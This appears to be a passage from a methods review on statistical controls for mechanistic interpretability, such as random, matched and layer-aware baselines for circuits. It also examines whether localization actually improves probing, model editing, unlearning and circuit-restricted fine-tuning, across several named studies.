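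In the first three tests, the null hypothesis describes an ideal circuit, so a circuit passes if the data don't contradict it. With too little data, such a test would pass almost any circuit, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real fault. In the last two tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is not special enough, so a circuit passes only if the data reject it.

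The equivalence test checks whether a circuit does everything the full model does on a task. If it does, its score should be above the full model's about as often as below it. The induction circuit scored higher than the full model on 3% of inputs, greater-than on 7%, docstring on 10% and IOI on 24%. All four therefore lack something that the full model has. The Tracr circuits match their models exactly by design.

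The independence test shuffles scores instead of activations across examples. Shi and colleagues ablated the circuit and measured how strongly the remaining network's scores depended on the full model's scores for the same inputs. They shuffled the full model's scores to get a null distribution. For induction, $p$ was 0.669, so they found no sign that the rest of the network still carried information about the task. For IOI and docstring, $p$ was 0.01. They report 0.000 for greater-than, which is possible because their formula doesn't add the 1 that Phipson and Smyth recommend.

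**Minimality.** An edge is unnecessary if removing it hardly changes the circuit's score. To judge how small a change is, Shi and colleagues compared it with the effect of adding a random path to the circuit and then removing one of the new edges, which presumably does nothing important. They repeated this at least 1,000 times per circuit. The main text lists docstring among the circuits that pass, but according to the appendix, only induction and the Tracr circuits do, and less than half of docstring's edges stand out from the random ones. About half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit could be removed without making the circuit less faithful.

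**Sufficiency.** This is the comparison with random circuits. Let $F(M, C)$ be the average squared difference between the task scores of the model $M$ and a circuit $C$, so that lower values mean a more faithful circuit. For a candidate $C^*$ and random circuits $C^r$, the null hypothesis is

$$P\big(F(M, C^*) < F(M, C^r)\big) < 0.9 .$$

At a significance level of 0.05, the candidate circuit has to beat at least 96 of 100 random circuits. The induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90%.

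A small circuit can beat a random one that includes nearly the whole network, because the random one almost always lacks part of the mechanism. If a circuit has 40 edges and a random circuit keeps each edge with probability 0.9, the random circuit keeps all 40 only $0.9^{40} \approx 1.5\%$ of the time. Shi and colleagues argue that if a circuit were ideal, a random circuit should match it about as often as it contains all of the ideal circuit's edges. The induction circuit came closer to this pattern than the docstring circuit.

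Shi and colleagues tested partial necessity by comparing the damage from ablating each candidate circuit with the damage from ablating random circuits of the same size. When the random circuits came from the rest of the network, ablating each of the four candidates did significantly more damage. When they came from the whole network, and so could include the candidate's own edges, the docstring circuit no longer passed the test.

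For IOI and greater-than, Shi and colleagues found that ablating the entire network did less damage than ablating the circuit alone when they replaced activations with those from a similar input, such as a sentence with different names. This didn't happen when they replaced activations with zeros. One possible reason is that overwriting the whole network makes "Mary" and "John" equally likely, while overwriting part of it can make the wrong name more likely than the right one. Shi and colleagues conclude that ablation damage alone isn't enough to judge a circuit.

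These random circuits match the candidate's size but not how its components are distributed across layers. Shi and colleagues built them from random walks through the network, from input to output. Suppose the network has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each step of the walk is equally likely to go to any head in a later layer or to the output. The first step is equally likely to land on any of the 144 heads or the output, so the walk passes through the first layer only 12/145 of the time, or 8%. When the walk first reaches the last layer or the output, it is equally likely to land on any of those 13 nodes, so it passes through the last layer 12/13 of the time, or 92%. A candidate that uses early layers could beat the random circuits partly because they contain few early components.

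### Random sets that matched the circuit

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from a collision, by whether they came from a top quark. The part they searched has four layers of four heads. They ablated each head separately and took the six with the largest effects as their circuit.

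With the other ten heads set to zero, the AUROC was 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the full model. They then drew 200 random sets of six heads. These averaged 0.869 with a standard deviation of 0.125, and eight did at least as well as the circuit. That gives

$$p = \frac{1+8}{201} \approx 0.045 .$$

The circuit scores only 0.67 standard deviations above the random mean but higher than 96% of the random sets. The two figures differ because many random sets score above 0.93 while a few score below 0.65, which lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation. Rai and Ganguly rightly prefer the percentile. By the standard of Shi and colleagues' sufficiency test, outscoring 192 of 200 random sets is good evidence that the circuit beats at least 90% of all random sets ($p \approx 0.001$), but not that it beats at least 95% ($p \approx 0.33$).

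There are 8,008 ways to choose six heads from 16. If 4% of them match the circuit, that is about 320 sets, though with sampling error the number could be anywhere from roughly 140 to 620. Rai and Ganguly say that their circuit is not uniquely good, and suggest that the model has learned a somewhat redundant representation.

The average random set keeps 77% of the full model's gain over chance, partly because the ablation removes only attention heads and leaves the MLPs and embeddings in place. A probe trained on the embeddings averaged over a jet's particles already had an AUROC of 0.918.

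Depth may explain part of the circuit's advantage. The circuit has two heads in the first layer, three in the second, none in the third and one in the fourth. Only 5.9% of all six-head sets have at least five heads in the first two layers. A random set takes 1.5 of its heads from the third layer on average, and ablating three of the four heads there had no significant effect.

Rai and Ganguly describe no matching by layer, but it would be easy to do here. The number of sets with the circuit's distribution over layers is

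$$\binom{4}{2}\binom{4}{3}\binom{4}{1} = 96,$$

including the circuit itself. Testing all of them would take less computation than the 200 random sets did. Xu's rule against overlap would be impossible to follow, though, because the second layer has only one head outside the circuit.

### Random sets that all failed

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used the automated procedure ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy from a repeated sequence, for example to predict D after A B C D … A B C. They used five sets of words that differed in how common the words were, and three independent samples of each, which gave 75 circuits across the five models. Each circuit outperformed all 100 random sets with the same number of edges by a wide margin, so $p = 1/101$, or about 0.01, for each.

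This result is compatible with the jet study because the jet study's random baseline is harder to beat. The jet circuit keeps 6 of 16 heads, so a random set shares 2.25 heads with it on average. In the largest Pythia model, the circuits keep 2.8% of 80,581 edges, so a random set contains on average 2.8% of a circuit's edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues also drew the edges without requiring them to connect. Copying needs a chain of at least three edges, from the embedding to a head that records the previous token, then to an induction head, then to the output. The chance that a random set contains a given chain of three is about $0.028^3$, or 2 in 100,000.

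Even carefully chosen edges can fail if they don't connect. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a refined version of edge attribution patching, which scores each edge separately and keeps the highest-scoring ones. At the same size as the ACDC circuits, its selections were only 2% to 15% accurate in the four larger models, compared with 88% to 96% for ACDC. They attribute the low accuracy to disconnected sets of edges. Beating random edges is therefore a weak test, and connected random paths like those of Shi and colleagues would be a better one.

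The outcome also depends on what counts as keeping a component. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the selected edges, while many studies keep all outgoing edges of any component with at least one selected edge. For the edges the circuits shared, this second method raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. It would help random sets even more. In the largest model, a random 2.8% of the edges would include at least one from about nine in ten components, so the method would leave most of the network intact.

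### Two pathways to the same answer

A circuit can outperform every random set of components and still not be the only circuit that produces the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with two pathways combined by an OR, where either one is enough.

To put numbers on this, suppose a network has 100 components. Pathway A uses five of them, pathway B uses five others, and the remaining 90 do nothing for the task. Keeping only A preserves the behaviour, and so does keeping only B. A random set of five works only if it happens to be A or B, which has a probability of

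$$\frac{2}{\binom{100}{5}} = \frac{2}{75{,}287{,}520} .$$

A and B would each outperform all 100 random sets, giving each a p-value of about 0.01. A researcher who found A would have no hint that B existed.

The necessity test gives a very different result. Ablating A changes nothing, because B still works. A random set of five does destroy the behaviour if it includes at least one component from each pathway. The probability of that is

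$$1 - 2\,\frac{\binom{95}{5}}{\binom{100}{5}} + \frac{\binom{90}{5}}{\binom{100}{5}} \approx 4.5\% .$$

So about 1 in 22 random sets does more damage when ablated than a fully sufficient circuit does. A researcher who tested only necessity would reject A, even though a sufficiency test alone would suggest that A is the whole mechanism.

If the behaviour needs both pathways, ablating either one destroys it. Xu found something similar after retraining the codeword model from a different random seed. The new model's accuracy was 52.6%. Ablating four heads in its last two layers lowered this to 27.3%, and ablating the four first-layer heads from the original model's circuit lowered it to 25.1%. Ablating random heads from the last two layers left it at 51.8%. The first two sets share no heads, so a researcher who found either one could have presented it as a circuit that clearly beats a matched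 control.

In the largest Pythia model, only 21% to 27% of the edges recurred in all three circuits found with words of the same frequency. Yet a circuit found on one sample was 99.0% to 101.7% as accurate on the other samples as on its own. Ablating a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases, and to at most 0.44% in the rest. A plain OR, in which either of two pathways is enough, can't explain this, because the other pathway would still have worked after the ablation.

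A shared core $K$ with interchangeable additions explains both results:

$$\text{behaviour} = K \wedge (A \vee B).$$

Keeping $K$ and either $A$ or $B$ preserves the behaviour. Ablating $K$ and $A$ together destroys it, because $B$ is useless without $K$.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the additions by starting with the core, the edges common to all five word sets, and adding the edges that appeared for only one set. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the word set those edges came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 1.0 point. The additions therefore contribute something that random edges don't, but their contribution isn't specific to the words ACDC used to select them. Without the core, the additions had 0% accuracy.

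To check that their methods could detect separate mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue in the prompt. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and in those models the circuits differed in both function and structure. It is therefore unlikely that the circuits in Pythia appeared interchangeable only because the test was insensitive.

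### Scrambled weights

Comparing a circuit found by ACDC with random sets of components is also unfair, because the circuit was selected by a search and the random sets weren't. Choosing the best of many layers creates the same problem, which was solved by repeating the whole search in every shuffled run. For circuits, we can run the same search on a network that shouldn't contain the mechanism.

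The 2023 paper by Conmy and colleagues that introduced ACDC used an early version of this control, with reset networks that keep the architecture but have scrambled weights. If a search finds an equally good "circuit" in a reset network, finding one in the trained network is little evidence of what that network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same principle in its probing experiments, which use 100 randomized networks.

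A network with scrambled weights may give nearly the same output for every input. A circuit with almost no edges could then reproduce that output very well and count as highly faithful, even though the network can't do the task. Scoring both this circuit and the original network's circuit on the task itself avoids this problem. It also helps to report the scrambled network's accuracy next to its circuit's, since the network may fail completely.

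### Shuffled donors

Activation patching needs controls for both the location patched and the activation inserted. Comparing a head with random heads from the same layer tests whether the choice of head matters. Inserting an activation from an unrelated example, called a shuffled donor, tests whether the information in the inserted activation matters.

Suppose that, in the sentence "The dogs near the gate", replacing a certain head's activation with one from any other example lowers the preference for "bark" by 1 unit, just by disrupting the computation. If the other example, called the donor, has a singular subject, the preference drops by 3 more units, for a total effect of 4. A donor with another plural subject has an effect of 1, and a random donor has an average effect of 2.5 if half the donors are singular. Subtracting the random donor's effect from the singular donor's leaves 1.5,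 which is only half of the effect of number, while subtracting the plural donor's effect leaves all 3. The better control is therefore a donor that shares the property under test but differs in other ways.

Shuffled inputs can also make the usual recovery score unreliable. For their path patching, Rai and Ganguly ran the model on each jet and then on a corrupted version with the particles of another jet. They inserted one head's original activation into the corrupted run and calculated

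$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupt}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{corrupt}}},$$

where $L$ is the model's average preference for "top quark" over "background". A score of 1 means that the patch restores the original average.

Shuffling whole inputs within a batch moves the outputs to different examples but leaves their average the same. A patching score that divides by the difference between the average outputs before and after corruption then has a denominator of zero, even though nearly every individual answer may have changed. Rai and Ganguly's main corruption came close to this, with averages of 0.021 before and 0.089 after. They interpret one first-layer head's score of 4.25 as a sign that it recovers most of the signal, but multiplying that score by the denominator of −0.068 shows that the patch lowered the average preference for "top quark" by 0.29. Calculating the change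 separately for top-quark jets and background jets would show whether the head restores the classification.

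## Whether localization finds better places to probe, edit or train

A circuit can outperform random components under ablation and still be no better than an arbitrarily chosen place to probe, edit or train. Information persists in the residual stream, so a probe may read it just as well several layers after the circuit wrote it, and a researcher may be able to overwrite it there without changing the circuit.

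For such purposes we want to know the gain from localization. Let $P(S)$ be the held-out performance of a probe, an edit or a training run that is restricted to a set $S$ of layers, heads or neurons, after the researcher has tuned it. If $S^*$ is the localized set, the gain is

$$G = P(S^*) - \mathbb{E}_R\,[P(R)],$$

where $R$ is a random set with as many members as $S^*$ and the same tuning. Comparing $S^*$ with the whole network doesn't measure this gain, because restricting a method to fewer components can help by itself.

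### Selected and random neurons

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a language model would answer a medical question wrongly. They used four models and about 21,000 questions per model. The probes read the MLP neurons of one layer at the point where the model begins its answer. The researchers selected neurons by ranking all 11,008 or 14,336 in the layer by how well each alone separated wrong answers from correct ones. The table gives AUROC.

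| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 |

The gain from selection is below 0.01 in every model. Selected neurons beat random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50, and the two perform about the same near 300. Selected neurons beat the whole layer by 0.014 to 0.048, but random neurons beat it by almost as much. Without the random sets, selection would have looked useful. The probe on the whole layer probably overfits, because it has at least 11,008 weights and only about 17,000 training examples.

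Redundancy can explain why the curves converge. Suppose every neuron carries a noisy copy of one shared signal $z$, so that neuron $j$ has the activation $a_j = g_j z + \varepsilon_j$, with independent noise of variance 1. Let $z$ have a standard deviation of 1 within each class and class averages that differ by $D$. The best linear combination of the neurons estimates $z$ with an error variance of $1/\sum_j g_j^2$, so with normal distributions

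$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1 + 1/\sum_j g_j^2}}\right).$$

More neurons remove the noise $\varepsilon_j$, but they can't improve on $z$ itself. For $D = 1.25$, with $g_j^2 = 1$ for selected neurons and 0.1 for random ones, the formula gives:

| Number of neurons | Selected | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.734 | 0.605 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.734 |
| 50 | 0.809 | 0.790 |
| 300 | 0.811 | 0.808 |

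The random neurons are ten times weaker by this measure, but 300 of them recover nearly the whole signal. Vankadaru and colleagues found some evidence of a shared signal, since the direction along which the activations varied most gave an AUROC between 0.763 and 0.791 by itself.

However, that signal may partly reflect which dataset a question came from. The study pooled four datasets with very different error rates. BioMistral, for example, answered 61% of the questions wrong in a set of medical exam questions, but only 4.5% in an automatically generated set about research papers. Based on our calculation from the published counts, a classifier that ranks questions only by their dataset's error rate would have an AUROC of 0.72 for BioMistral, 0.77 for Meditron, 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA and 0.67 for Llama.

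For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the dataset baseline is within 0.03 of the probe. When Vankadaru and colleagues trained and tested PMC-LLaMA's probe on a single set of exam questions, it scored only 0.600 on one set and 0.586 on the other. A few hundred random neurons can probably reveal a prompt's format, so selected and random neurons may converge partly because many neurons carry that information. Llama's probe shows the same convergence but scores far above its dataset baseline, which suggests that format is not the whole explanation. Comparing selected and random neurons within each dataset would show how much of the convergence is due to format.

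The selected neurons were not clearly better places to intervene either. Changing their activations moved the model's output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons (95% confidence interval for the difference: −0.0002 to 0.0096). Stronger interventions didn't make the answers more accurate. None of the 16 model-dataset combinations showed a significant advantage after correction for multiple tests, though several had fewer than 50 wrong answers to test on.

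These neurons were chosen for their predictive accuracy, which should favour probing, whereas a circuit search selects components for their effect on the output. To test whether circuits identify better layers to probe, a researcher could train the same probe at the circuit's layers and at random layers of similar depth. Retraining both probes on activations shuffled across examples would then show how much each one overfits.

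### Causal tracing and the choice of layer to edit

Model editing changes a network's weights so that it gives a different answer to a particular question. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether editing works best at the layer that stores the original fact, using 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J could complete correctly.

They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original MLP activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns:

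$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noise}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noise}}}.$$

Hase and colleagues restored five layers at a time and took the largest effect at any token. They then edited the model with ROME, a method that changes one MLP weight matrix, to make it give a false answer. They measured success by the rewrite score, which is the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

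$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

Facts with a large tracing effect at a layer were generally not easier to rewrite there, as they should have been if tracing found the right place to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most layers. In a regression across layers and facts, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

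There was little variation for tracing to explain. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably reflects poor results at the last layer. Editing at layer 6 therefore gained at most three points over any other tested layer except the last.

Near-perfect scores can't explain the whole result. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance in editing success on average. Causal tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points, when the edit had to restore the correct answer to a noisy prompt, which is nearly the same task as tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

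Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information the network stores at other layers. If so, causal tracing would correctly show where information about a fact appears during a forward pass, but not where an edit works best. They tested only GPT-J and GPT2-XL, and caution that larger models may behave differently.

### Optimised edits at random heads

An inferior edit can make localization look more useful than it is. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows this with an existing method for making a model's answers more truthful. The method trains a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B and picks the 16 heads whose probes best separate true from false answers. It then shifts each selected head's output along the difference between its average activations for true and false answers.

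With this edit, the chosen heads outperformed 16 random sets of 16 heads ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). But the edit and the choice of heads were based on the same activations. Where a probe does badly, the difference between the averages is also likely to be mostly noise, so the random heads received worse edits.

Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. If $o$ contains the outputs of all heads in a layer and $W$ is the matrix that maps them to the residual stream, the edit adds

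$$\langle a, o \rangle\, W b ,$$

where training adjusts the vectors $a$ and $b$, and $b$ is zero outside the chosen heads. At the 16 chosen heads, this worked about as well as fine-tuning the output matrices of the attention layers without restricting the edit to particular heads. It often worked just as well at the random heads.

They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five were as effective, and none of those five had high probing accuracy. If the sample is representative, about 200 of the 1,024 heads would be as effective, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70 to 430.

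The edits at random heads were not completely local, because only $b$ was restricted. The strength of the edit could still depend, through the vector $a$, on the output of every head in the layer. A stricter test would restrict both vectors. The heads selected by probing also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may still matter for how the model ranks given answers. But someone who only wants truthful generated answers and is able to train the edit gains little from finding those heads first.

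### Facts stored in known weights

Unlearning means editing a trained model to remove information. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) concluded from controlled experiments that no fixed set of parameters has to change for unlearning to work. But in most models nobody knows which weights store a fact, so a poor result might only mean that the localization method failed.

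Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this in *LACUNA* by choosing in advance which weights would store the facts. They trained language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on text about a group could change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then used existing unlearning methods to remove three groups' details, and measured whether the methods mainly changed the weights that stored those details. They measured this with an AUROC over weights, where 0.5 is chance.

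For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. Yet it removed the addresses from the model's answers almost as well as OracleGrad, a simple method that Boglioni and colleagues restricted to the correct weights. So a method can suppress a fact in the output while changing weights almost indiscriminately.

The correct location may matter more for keeping a fact forgotten. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models again on details of other people and asked for each forgotten address up to 200 times. The OracleGrad models leaked the fewest addresses, but the SimNPO models were just as resistant for phone numbers and driver's licences.

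This is the best evidence that accurate localization could help, but it doesn't isolate the effect of location. OracleGrad used a different training objective from SimNPO and changed a much smaller share of the weights. Comparing OracleGrad on the correct weights with OracleGrad on an equal number of random weights would measure $G$. The experiment also confined facts to a small set of weights, which ordinary training may not do.

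Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) report in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that unlearning and editing results differ starkly between localization methods. One type of method selects components with a large causal effect on the output, while another selects the MLPs that look up the fact. The baselines include random components with the same number of parameters. Guo and colleagues suspect that changing the components with a large causal effect may leave the fact extractable in other ways. If so, Hase and colleagues' result for causal tracing needn't apply to every localization method.

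### Fine-tuning only the circuit

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often damages its other abilities. Some methods try to prevent this by finding the circuit for the task and freezing everything else. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared training only the circuit with training all components and with training a random set. Each component was a weight matrix in an attention head or MLP. The circuit had 800 components, about a fifth of the total, and the random set had the same number, with the same ratio of attention to MLP components.

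Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on five tasks, including arithmetic and sentiment classification, while trying to preserve its accuracy on science questions. Training only the circuit worked better than training everything, but not substantially better than training the random set. They suggest that training fewer parameters makes optimisation easier. If they had compared the circuit only with full fine-tuning, this benefit would have seemed specific to the circuit, just as the benefit in the medical study would have seemed specific to the selected neurons if they had been compared only with the whole layer.

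They attribute the lack of a gain to changes in the circuit during training. To measure these, they estimated the causal effect $I$ of every connection before and after fine-tuning and added up the differences:

$$\text{circuit distance} = \sum_{i \to j} \left| I_{\text{before}}(i \to j) - I_{\text{after}}(i \to j) \right| .$$

The circuits changed even for examples the model had answered correctly before training. A circuit found beforehand may therefore leave out components the model will need later, and freezing those components hinders training.

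Larger circuits leave out fewer of these components. Chen and colleagues tried sizes from 500 to 4,000 on the arithmetic task and got the best results at about 3,000 to 3,500, where they say the circuit surpasses the random set. But a circuit of that size covers nearly 80% of all components, so a random set of the same size contains about 80% of the circuit on average, and the two can differ only a little. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training at this size is close to ordinary fine-tuning.

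In another test, they used the circuit found after full fine-tuning to choose which components of the original model to train. This improved accuracy on both arithmetic and the science questions, which supports their explanation. The method isn't practical, though, because it requires a full fine-tuning run first.

Chen and colleagues also try to explain why unlearning studies often report large gains over random choice. They argue that such studies usually remove factual knowledge, which depends mostly on MLPs, and that the MLP parts of circuits change less during training. They compared unlearning hazardous biological knowledge, tested by the WMDP-Bio benchmark, with unlearning induction. They measured forgetting as one minus accuracy on the unlearned task, and retention as accuracy on the science questions.

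| Unlearned task | Trained components | Forgetting | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| WMDP-Bio | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| WMDP-Bio | Circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Induction | Circuit | 0.955 | 0.367 |

The circuit's gain over random components is 0.020 in forgetting and 0.016 in retention on WMDP-Bio, compared with 0.003 and 0.008 on induction. The gains are larger on WMDP-Bio, as predicted, but by less than two percentage points. With only one knowledge task and one skill task, this is weak evidence for a general difference between knowledge and skills.

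### Predicted layers to duplicate

Some models reason better if they run a block of neighbouring layers twice in the same forward pass. Finding the best block normally requires testing many. *CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) predicts the best block in under five minutes from activation statistics, such as how much each layer changes the residual stream.

Panuganti tests the predictions against a grid of other blocks in two models, rather than against randomly drawn blocks. In Mistral-7B, the predicted block was the best of 12. It raised accuracy on a small reasoning test by 41.2 points, from 29.4% to 70.6%, while the next best block raised it by 29.4 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, Panuganti judged the predicted block the best of 10. A random pick would have found the best block with probability 1/12 in Mistral-7B and 1/10 in Qwen2.5-7B.

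The evidence is weaker than these ranks suggest. The reported scores on the reasoning test are all multiples of 1/17, so the test probably had only 17 questions, and the gap between the two best blocks in Mistral would be two questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the table of predictions lists a block starting at layer 6, but the validation results list one starting at layer 3. In a third model, Phi-4, one of the method's two scores, the stability score, ranked the best-known block sixth of 114 candidates. Panuganti developed the method partly by studying where known blocks lay, so Phi-4 is not an independent test.

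On a broader test of 250 questions, duplicating the predicted block lowered accuracy by 5.6 points in Mistral-7B and 1.6 points in Qwen2.5-7B. Four smaller models improved by 0.4 to 10.0 points (0.4 points is one question). Panuganti compared these scores only with the unmodified models, so the improvement could come from the extra computation. Duplicating random blocks of the same length would show how much of the improvement depends on the prediction.
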